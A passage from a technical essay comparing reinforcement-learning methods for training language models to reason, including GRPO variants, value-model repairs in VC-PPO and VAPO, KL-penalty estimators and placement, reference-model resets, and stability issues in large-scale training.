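| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| Leave-one-out | +1.00 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| PPO with an exact value of 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | 0.19 |

The leave-one-out advantages are exactly 4/3 of Dr. GRPO's. Liu and colleagues show that the factor is always G/(G − 1) for a group of G responses. Including a response's own reward in the mean therefore only shrinks the expected gradient, to three quarters of its true size in a group of four and 98 per cent in a group of 64. A slightly higher learning rate compensates. The methods otherwise differ mostly in how they use the reference model. RLOO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward of the whole response, while GRPO adds it to the loss token by token.

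Removing the division by the standard deviation has a larger effect on step size. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so removing the division cuts the advantages at least in half, although Lambert writes that it scales them up. A developer who switches from GRPO to Dr. GRPO without changing the learning rate therefore also takes smaller training steps.

Implementations of GRPO still differed in 2026. Yan and colleagues use the Dr. GRPO form, which has no KL term and doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Jayadas and colleagues kept the division by the standard deviation and a KL penalty with β = 0.001 when they trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards, using groups of only five answers. With every random seed, a reward of 1 for an exact match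 and 0 otherwise did worse than the two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words, even when they scored the models by exact matches. They had expected the choice of reward to matter because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, and five answers that all miss the exact wording get the same reward of 0, even if some are close.

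## VAPO: keeping the value model for long reasoning

DeepSeekMath dropped the value model because it took a lot of memory and compute and was hard to train. In spring 2025, two papers from ByteDance's Seed research group argued that a value model is worth keeping for long reasoning, where responses may run to thousands of tokens, if its training is fixed. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) explained why ordinary PPO fails on such reasoning and proposed a corrected version, VC-PPO. A month later, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended VC-PPO and reported better results than GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also has no value model.

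### Why unmodified PPO collapsed

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples to write out its reasoning before answering. A verifier gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They set the KL penalty to zero because a policy can't exploit a rule the way it can exploit a learned reward model, so the run had no reference model. They initialized the value model from a reward model's weights and set λ to 0.95, both common choices in RLHF. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the cause had to lie in the advantages.

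One fault was starting the value model from a reward model's weights. As noted for InstructGPT, its forecasts are initially too low partway through a response and rise as the response nears completion, so every token seems to improve the forecast. If the forecast rises by 0.01 per token, a token far from the end gets an advantage of 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = +0.20 whether it is good or bad, while the last token gets about +0.01. Yuan and colleagues measured this bias towards early tokens and blame it for the shrinking responses. Forecasts that are too low may also encourage stopping early. If the forecast halfway is −3, ending there with a wrong answer gives a reward of −1, an apparent gain of 2.

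The other fault was that the final reward has less weight in the advantage estimates for earlier tokens. In generalised advantage estimation, its weight for a token k places before the last is λᵏ.

| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |

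(The zeros are numbers below 10⁻³⁰.) The value model's training targets usually come from the same calculation. With λ = 0.95, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the value model's own forecasts for the next hundred or so positions, so the verifier's score does little to correct the bias inherited from the reward model's weights.

### Three repairs to the value model

Value pretraining improves the value model's starting point by training it before the policy starts to learn. The trainer freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the value model on their final rewards. Yuan and colleagues saw the value loss drop quickly as the forecasts moved into the right range, then more slowly. They interpret the slower phase as the value model learning which tokens help. They compared three lengths of pretraining on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics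 Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. They suspect overfitting in the longest run.

The second repair gives the value model and the policy separate values of λ. With λ = 1, the value model's target at every token is the final reward, so the reward signal does not fade at tokens far from the end. The policy keeps a lower λ because its gradient is more sensitive to noise. With the value model's λ fixed at 1, AIME accuracy was 34.3 per cent for a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3 for 0.95, 41.9 for 0.99 and 29.4 for 1.

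Yuan and colleagues state that any value function can be used here without biasing the policy gradient. Their derivation supports this only for the value estimate used as the baseline. It doesn't cover the later estimates that replace part of the reward when λ is below 1, so the second repair depends on the first.

VAPO adds a policy λ that depends on the response's length l:

λ = 1 − 1 / (αl)

With α = 0.05, λ is 0.95 for a 400-token response and 0.9975 for an 8,000-token one. The weights on later changes in the forecast add up to roughly αl, so the estimate depends mainly on about the next 5 per cent of the response, whatever its length. The final reward still has a weight of only about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, at the first token. For most of the response, VAPO's policy therefore learns from the value model's forecasts and hardly at all from the verifier directly.

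### Scores and ablations

With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics benchmark, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. VC-PPO's advantage didn't extend to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GRPO scored 49.4 and VC-PPO 48.8.

VAPO also used Qwen2.5-32B, without supervised fine-tuning. Besides the three repairs, it adopted four changes that don't concern the value model. Yue and colleagues removed each of the seven changes in turn and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per question.

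| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO with one λ for policy and value model | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO with losses averaged within each response | 53 |
| VAPO without the supervised loss on correct responses | 54 |
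| VAPO with one response per prompt | 55 |

Removing each of the seven changes separately lowers the score by amounts that add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between VAPO and PPO, so the changes depend heavily on one another. Without value pretraining, the other six add little.

The lead of 10 points over DAPO overstates what the value model contributed. DAPO already had the higher clipping limit and the token-level averaging, but not the supervised loss. Without that loss, VAPO leads by 4 points, or about one of the 30 questions on AIME 2024. Three VAPO runs all peaked between 60 and 61, so a lucky run doesn't explain the lead, but a difference in how the two teams set up their training might.

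The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) raises another objection in *FIPO*, that the value models in VC-PPO and VAPO learned from models already fine-tuned on long reasoning and so may have brought in outside knowledge. This conflicts with the VAPO paper, which says that none of its experiments used supervised fine-tuning data. FIPO has no value model. It scales each token's advantage according to how far the current policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of later tokens, relative to the old policy. On the same base model and DAPO's public data, this raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 50 per cent to a peak of 58, settling at about 56. Most of VAPO's gain is thus attainable without a value model, though FIPO still gives different tokens different advantages.

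### What token-level credit adds

Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one failed attempt, it sets up the problem, finds a key insight, makes a sign error and then writes a wrong conclusion.

| | Setup | Insight | Sign error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after the step | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Advantage, exact value model with λ = 0 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
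| Advantage, group mean of 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The value model's four advantages add up to −0.5, the actual reward minus the expected reward. Using the group mean as the baseline instead assigns the full −0.5 to every step. Both methods give the same expected gradient, but token-level credit makes the gradient estimate less noisy, so the policy can learn as much from fewer responses.

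Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated the chance of success after each step of solutions to MATH problems and found that most steps barely changed it. An advantage shared across a whole solution makes all of its steps more likely or all of them less likely, so estimating a separate advantage for each step could avoid adjusting many steps that made little difference.

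### How accurate value models are

All of this assumes that the value model's forecasts are good, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that they were poor in PPO. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with carefully tuned PPO, then estimated the true value at each step by sampling 256 continuations from it. The share of forecasts within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65 per cent. For most of training, the value model was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps are less similar to its training data.

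VinePPO replaces the value model with sampling. From each step, the current policy writes nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimate of that step's value. Between 70 and 90 per cent of these estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out on both MATH and GSM8K. It differed from PPO only in how it estimated value, so its better results than PPO's are good evidence that better credit assignment improves training. This doesn't refute VAPO, which appeared later and changed how the value model learns, but a value model doesn't necessarily provide useful token-level credit just because PPO includes one.

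A common check can miss the problem. Explained variance is the share of the variation in final rewards that the forecasts account for:

1 − Var(reward − forecast) / Var(reward)

Kazemnejad and colleagues' value models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on this measure. A value model can probably score that high by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't rank the possible next steps within a problem.

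Explained variance is more useful for deciding whether a value model works as a baseline. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *EVPO* that when explained variance is zero or negative, the value model adds more noise than a plain average of the rewards would. In their PPO run on the puzzle game Sokoban, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. Their method checks explained variance at every step and uses the average reward as the baseline whenever it isn't positive.

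| Task | PPO | GRPO | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31% | 16% | 60% |
| FrozenLake, a grid game with random slips | 61% | 23% | 68% |
| WebShop, simulated shopping | 25% | 14% | 30% |
| Competition mathematics | 37% | 38% | 42% |

Each score comes from only 32 test prompts with 16 attempts per prompt, so the mathematics result is a tie. The value model helped most in tasks with many turns.

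It is unclear whether larger value models forecast better. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between random seeds. The researchers suggest that a single pass through a network is too little computation to judge a half-finished solution. Their alternative model receives the policy's average success rate in its prompt, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its forecasts were more accurate and policies trained with it performed better, but every forecast requires generating text.

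### Memory against samples

According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter value model needs 112 gigabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser state (the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for every weight). At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter value model needs 512 gigabytes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, gives this memory requirement as one of the main reasons methods like GRPO dominate.

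Sampling a group of responses for each prompt doesn't have to increase the total number of responses. VAPO's batches contained 8,192 responses, either one for each of 8,192 prompts or 16 for each of 512. With the total fixed, grouping means the policy sees fewer different prompts. VAPO did 5 points better with groups, even though its value model meant it didn't need them for a baseline, so its best version both needs a value model and sees fewer prompts per batch.

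VinePPO's extra sampling made its training steps up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. But it needed fewer steps, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. Long reasoning would change this trade-off. For a 10,000-token response divided into 20 reasoning steps, sampling nine continuations per step, with an average length of 5,000 tokens, would add 900,000 tokens.

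Using a smaller value model also saves memory. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that one value model with 1.7 billion parameters couldn't guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, but the average of two could. Two copies trained on the same data made nearly identical forecasts, so each learned from a different half of the responses to every prompt. By the 16-byte estimate, the pair needs 54 gigabytes and a full-size value model needs 224. Measured peak memory, which includes everything else on the processors, fell by about 20 per cent. With two 4-billion-parameter value models, the policy scored about 3 points higher than with GRPO. Larger value models also produced better policies in these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the flat errors that Shan and colleagues reported.

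Developers can also share a value model between policies. *V₀* (2026) describes a value model that takes a record of the policy's abilities as part of its input, so it needs no retraining when the policy changes. It forecasts only at the prompt, so it provides a baseline but doesn't assign credit within the response. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the trainer freezes the value model after an ordinary PPO run, then uses its forecasts as the policy's only reward.

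### One response per prompt

The case for value models grew stronger in 2026 as developers trained models to use tools over many turns. These models' responses vary greatly in length, and a group of responses can't be used for training until the last one is complete. With a value model, each response can be used as soon as it is complete.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. It scored 97.3 per cent on AIME 2025 with a Python tool, compared with 93.5 for GRPO with the same clipping rule. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it scored 29.8 and GRPO scored 27.0. The result depended on updating the value model twice for each policy update and freezing its attention layers. AIME accuracy fell to 95.0 with one value update per policy update, and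 to 90.6, below GRPO, when all layers were trainable. Unmodified VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps in this setting. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the method to train it.

In the largest direct comparison, *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a value model against a modern version of GRPO, both with groups. At 397 billion parameters, the value model raised the average over five benchmarks from 85.1 to 87.3. At 35 billion, it raised the average over seven benchmarks from 76.4 to 80.5, but part of that gain came from using the value model to choose prompts of medium difficulty. With prompts chosen at random, the score was 79.0. Each training step took 27 to 40 per cent longer than with GRPO, and the experiments did not systematically test variation between random seeds.

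Shen and colleagues also improved value pretraining by adding responses from stronger policies. Only 5 per cent of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62 per cent late in training. A value model pretrained on the initial policy's responses alone would therefore have almost no correct long responses to learn from. Like Hou and colleagues, they set α to 1.5 in the formula for λ, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.51 at the first token. Both groups' training therefore relied much less on the value model's forecasts than VAPO's did.

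A value model may not be essential even with one response per prompt. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline and reports stable training for 6,000 updates at 1.5 billion parameters and 1,450 at 30 billion. When Shen and colleagues ran this method on their 35-billion-parameter model, performance improved at first and then declined. The best score was 67.4, compared with 80.9 with a value model. On one of their two 1.5-billion-parameter models, the method scored slightly higher than training with a value model, 30.4 to 29.8. The kind of task also matters, as *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that token-level credit helps in long tool use but improves little on a single baseline per response when the model reasons in one turn.

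## Experiments that change or remove the reference model

PPO and GRPO both penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, but they estimate the drift with different formulas and apply the penalty in different places. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that some combinations of formula and placement can make training collapse. Other teams removed the reference model or replaced it during training with a newer copy of the policy.

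### Three estimates of one divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from the tokens the policy sampled. John Schulman described three estimates in a 2020 note, each calculated from the ratio u = π_ref / π_θ of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. The table applies them to the three-answer example when the policy has reached (0.33, 0.54, 0.13) and the true divergence is 0.12.

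| Estimate | Formula | If the sample is A or C | If it is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log u | −0.42 | +0.58 | 0.12 |
| K2 | ½ (log u)² | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| K3 | u − 1 − log u | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Shah and colleagues tested only K1 and K3, the estimators of KL divergence that are most common in practice. InstructGPT used K1, and GRPO uses K3. Both equal the true KL divergence on average. K2 varies little from sample to sample, but its average is slightly wrong.

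### In the reward or in the loss

A trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, as PPO does. It can also put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. By the product rule, the gradient of the average estimate has two parts:

∇ Σ π_θ K = Σ π_θ ∇K + Σ π_θ K ∇log π_θ

The loss placement computes only the first sum and the reward placement only the second, so either can miss part of the gradient.

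For K1, the first sum is Σ π_θ ∇log π_θ, which is zero, as shown for InstructGPT's penalty. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average.

For K3, differentiating gives ∇K3 = (1 − u) ∇log π_θ. The 1 again contributes nothing on average, which leaves

−Σ π_θ (π_ref / π_θ) ∇log π_θ = −Σ π_ref ∇log π_θ = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

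This is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is large when the policy rarely writes things that the reference model often would. The intended divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), is large when the policy often writes things that the reference model rarely would. In a long response, the gradient at each token is that of the opposite divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, given the text the policy has written so far.

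Putting K3 in the reward gives the remaining part, which is the correct gradient minus the gradient of the opposite divergence. The next table shows the average slope of each penalty with respect to B's logit. Training lowers the penalty, so a positive slope pushes B down towards the reference model's 0.30.

| | Policy (0.33, 0.54, 0.13) | Policy (0.05, 0.93, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.25 | 0.22 |
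| K1 in the reward | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.01 | −0.41 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.24 | 0.63 |

When K3 is used as a penalty in the reward, it is too weak at first and then pushes the policy in the wrong direction. At the second policy, K3 is 6.7 for A and C but 0.45 for B. The penalty is therefore largest for the answers the policy now rarely produces, so training moves the policy even further from the reference model.

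K3 in the loss always pulls the policy towards the reference model, but training ends at a different policy than it would with the intended penalty. With a reward of 1 for B and β = 0.1, the intended penalty lets B's probability rise to 0.9999. K3 in the loss stops it at about 0.93, because the opposite divergence heavily penalises very low probabilities for A and C. GRPO's penalty therefore doesn't lead to the optimum π* that PPO's penalty and DPO's derivation share.

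### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, with a verifier as the reward and the starting model as the reference. They sampled five responses per question, used the leave-one-out baseline, and tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They tested in-domain performance on two sets of mathematics problems and out-of-domain performance on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

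With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β tested except 0.1. Qwen's training was unstable at β = 1, but at β = 0.05 the model performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected from a penalty whose gradient averages zero. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about Qwen at β = 0.1. With K3 in the reward, both models partially or completely collapsed at every β tested.

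The other two configurations were stable, and K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were higher by a relative average of 6.2 per cent on in-domain tests and 19.1 per cent on out-of-domain tests. Llama's scores were 15.9 per cent higher in-domain and 3.7 per cent higher out-of-domain.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the biased gradient and recommend K1 in the reward as the default. However, they compare the two configurations at the same β, which can constrain the policy by different amounts in each. In the example above, K3 in the loss pulls the second policy toward the reference model almost three times as strongly as the correct penalty does. Lower values of β also gave better results in both configurations, so K3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it constrained the policy more. Comparing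 the configurations at equal distance from the reference model would separate the two explanations.

A further test supports the bias explanation. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both sums, which makes the gradient correct for K3 as well as K1. In 150-step runs with Qwen at β = 0.1, using either estimate in both places beat using K3 in the loss alone. K3 in both places did best on the out-of-domain tests, and K1 in the reward alone did best in-domain.

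These results don't show that a penalty is useful when the responses come from the current policy. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did best.

The penalty helped more in asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others keep updating the policy, so the old policy that generated a response may be many updates behind the current one. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005 and the Dr. GRPO algorithm. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10.

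| | Responses from the current policy | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | stable | unstable |
| K1 in the reward | stable | stable |
| K1 in the loss | often unstable | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | collapse at every β | unstable |
| K3 in the loss | stable | stable |

In the MATH evaluations, using K1 in the reward again scored higher than using K3 in the loss. All the estimates are biased here because the samples don't come from the current policy, so the derivations above no longer fully explain the ranking.

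### DeepSeek's corrected penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO, keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by the importance ratio ρ = π_θ / π_old:

corrected penalty = ρ ( u − 1 − log u )

The old policy samples the tokens, and the ratio reweights them to represent the current policy. For a single token in a given context, the average is

Σ π_old (π_θ / π_old) K3 = Σ π_θ K3 = KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

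This equality holds for any weights the policy might have, so the gradients of the two sides are equal too. The ratio matters even at the first step of a batch, when it equals 1, because its own gradient supplies the missing second sum. Differentiating the product gives

ρ [ (u − 1 − log u) + (1 − u) ] ∇log π_θ = −ρ log u ∇log π_θ

The terms in u cancel and leave the K1 estimate as the coefficient. (K2 in the loss has the same gradient when ρ is 1, although it is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.)

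The cancellation also removes a source of instability. Suppose the policy samples a token that it now considers 1,000 times less probable than the reference model does. The original penalty adds 999β to the token's gradient coefficient, while the corrected one adds 6.9β times the importance ratio. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the large weights cause noisy updates that gradually degrade the policy's responses.

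The correction is exact for each token but not for the whole response, partly because the old policy also generated the text before each token, and ρ doesn't correct for that. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the earlier tokens, and that product can grow very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, so a few responses would dominate the batch.

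The other reason applies even when the old and current policies are identical. A token can lead to text where the policy and the reference model disagree strongly. The divergence for whole responses penalizes the token for that later disagreement, as K1 in PPO's reward does, but the corrected penalty counts only the disagreement at the token's own position.

### Training without a reference model

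*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far. Like VC-PPO, DAPO checks final answers, so there is no reward model for the policy to exploit.

The run started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and used 17,000 mathematics questions with whole-number answers. Plain GRPO reached only 30 per cent on AIME 2024. One problem was entropy collapse, in which the policy concentrated its probability on a few tokens too early in training. Some groups then contained nearly identical responses, which left GRPO little to compare.

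DAPO counters this by raising the upper clipping limit on the ratio of new to old token probability from 1.2 to 1.28. With the limit at 1.2 (ε = 0.2), a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore mostly holds back rare tokens. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push rare tokens towards zero.

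It also changes how training handles responses that reach the length limit. By default, a truncated response counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring these responses helped, as did a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens of a 20,480-token limit. The other two changes weight all tokens equally and replace groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Changes added one after another | AIME 2024 |
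|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Gradual length penalty | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Replace groups with identical results | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47 per cent with the same base model and twice as many training steps. However, no row isolates the effect of removing the KL penalty, so the result shows that training can succeed without a reference model, but not whether removing the penalty helped. *DeepSeek-V3.2* offers some support for removing it from a separate project, reporting that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty or none can give better results for mathematics.

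In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that the case for removing the KL penalty applies mostly to base models, which have to change a lot before they reason well. Their run at Nvidia started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long reasoning because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When they trained it using GRPO without the penalty, its entropy fell sharply early on. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced this drop, but so did DAPO's clipping limit on its own, and the final method used both.

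The worst failure without a penalty occurred in much smaller models. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained two-layer transformers from scratch to reproduce short binary sequences in a transformed order, rewarding them only if the whole output was correct. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were wrong at the end of training.

| Sequence length | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
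| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |
| Target Policy Optimization | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

These runs had no pretrained model to stay near, so Kaddour's penalty measures the distance from the old policy. The experiment therefore doesn't test a fixed reference model. Its setup resembles the penalty variant in the original PPO paper. The experiment shows that clipping alone could not keep training stable when the trainer went through each batch four times. Target Policy Optimization, the method Kaddour proposes, also uses the old policy. It reweights that policy's probabilities for a group of responses according to their scores, then trains the policy to match the result.

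Dropping groups with identical rewards, as DAPO does, can increase error in GRPO. When Kaddour excluded such groups from GRPO's loss, in runs with 32 responses per group, the error on sequences of length 8 rose from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent. Those groups had still carried the KL penalty, and Kaddour suggests that they helped pull the policy back towards the old one. In DAPO they carry no KL penalty, so dropping them does not remove such a pull.

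### Resetting the reference during a long run

*DeepSeekMath* copied the policy into the reference model between its two rounds of GRPO, and DeepSeek-R1's training also replaced the reference model at intervals. *Scaling Up RL* later used such resets to extend training on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Each reset copied the policy into the reference model and cleared the optimiser state. The team usually reset when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving.

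| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting setup, without instruction following | improved, then became unstable |
| 2 | reset, same setup | improved again |
| 3 | added instruction following | improved until responses began repeating without ending |
| 4–5 | penalty for responses that don't end properly | shorter responses, then a plateau |
| 6–7 | two resets, 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | improved again |
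| 8 | limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, 16 responses per prompt | small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Over the whole sequence, which took about 16,000 GPU hours, the model gained 14.7 per cent on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong markup.

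Run 2 gives the clearest evidence for resets because it kept the same setup as run 1. When the team extended run 1 without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. But the reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser state. *Scaling Up RL* explains the benefit by saying that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. With β = 0.0001, this seems unlikely for most tokens. If the trainer applies K3 token by token, as GRPO does, the penalty can lower a token's coefficient by at most 0.0001, while typical advantages are around 1. The penalty can match an advantage of that size only when the reference model gives a sampled token about 10,000 times the probability that the policy does. Clearing the optimiser state may therefore account for much of the benefit.

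### Coverage collapse

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) gives a different reason for resets. It studies how easily a policy finds a best response to a prompt, using a measure called coverage, which is one divided by the probability of a best response, averaged over prompts. This is the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. A policy that gives a best response a fifth of the time on every prompt has a coverage of 5.

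Training can make coverage worse while the expected reward rises. Suppose answer A has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6, answer B has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and a thousand answers with zero reward share the remaining 0.2. The expected reward is 0.74. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an answer's logit is the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for A and 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for B. A's logit therefore rises faster because A is more probable, even though B has the higher reward. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, B's probability falls to about 0.11 before it recovers.

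Huang and colleagues prove that the fall can be far deeper. In their one-prompt example, the base model gives a best response with probability at least 1/6. Plain policy-gradient training still drives that probability close to zero, then needs a very large number of steps to raise it again. If ε is the allowed shortfall from the maximum reward, the worst coverage grows exponentially in 1/√ε, so dividing ε by four roughly squares it. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate logit for every response, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can be the cause.

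A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. To let the policy get close to the maximum reward, β has to be small, and a small β also lets the policy abandon the best response. Dropping a response that the base model gives a fifth of the time adds as little as log(1/0.8) = 0.22 to the divergence. (The theorem is about the intended divergence. GRPO's K3 follows the opposite one, which charges without limit for abandoning a response, so it might resist the collapse better, provided the policy still samples that response.)

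The proposed solution is a strong penalty with repeated resets. In each stage, the policy trains towards the optimum for the current reference model, and the result becomes the next reference. If every stage comes close enough to its optimum, then after T stages the shortfall is at most

β log(2C) / T

where C is the base model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, 25 stages bring the shortfall below 0.1. The theorem also guarantees that, for most prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, the total number of gradient steps grows only as a power of 1/ε.

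As with the repeated DPO stages described earlier, T exact stages with penalty β end at the same optimum as a single stage with the weaker penalty β/T. Resetting the reference model changes the path training takes to that optimum, but gives up as much protection against a faulty reward as weakening the penalty does. Huang and colleagues measure success by the reward as given, which suits an answer check. With a learned reward model, a developer may want to avoid reaching the maximum score.

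The theory also differs from current practice. Its full guarantees cover policies that adjust weights on fixed features, and it treats each response as a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens. It calls for a β comparable in size to the rewards and for nearly solving each stage before the next reset, whereas people training with GRPO often take one to four gradient steps per batch with a tiny β or none. Nvidia used a β of 0.0001, which is far too small for the strong penalty the theorem relies on, so its successful resets don't confirm the theory.

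## DeepSeek-V3.2: the old policy in large-scale training

The old policy hardly mattered in DeepSeekMath, which took one gradient step per batch and so kept the importance ratio at 1. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, was trained for thousands of reinforcement learning steps, and its post-training cost exceeded 10 per cent of its pretraining cost. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists four measures for keeping GRPO stable at this scale. One is the corrected KL penalty, and the other three deal with differences between the policy and the old policy.

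### Why the gap grows

Large batches use the hardware efficiently, and trainers split each one into minibatches to get several updates from it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues made four updates per batch in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes 16. By the 16th update, the policy has already changed 15 times since the old policy generated the responses.

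Generation also runs ahead of training. A reasoning model may generate from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens per answer, and most processors sit idle if the trainer waits for the slowest answer in a batch. According to Lambert, developers therefore commonly train asynchronously, so the weights that generated a response may be several updates out of date by the time the trainer uses it.

Developers generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with different software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Even with identical weights, the two give the same token slightly different probabilities because they differ in numerical precision and in how they divide up the calculation. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this turns training that looks on-policy into off-policy training. In MiniMax-M1, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was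 only about 0.9, and the reward didn't grow. MiniMax traced most of the error to the output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward then increased.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small numerical differences. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its successor. A tiny numerical difference can make the router choose another expert, which abruptly changes the token's probability.

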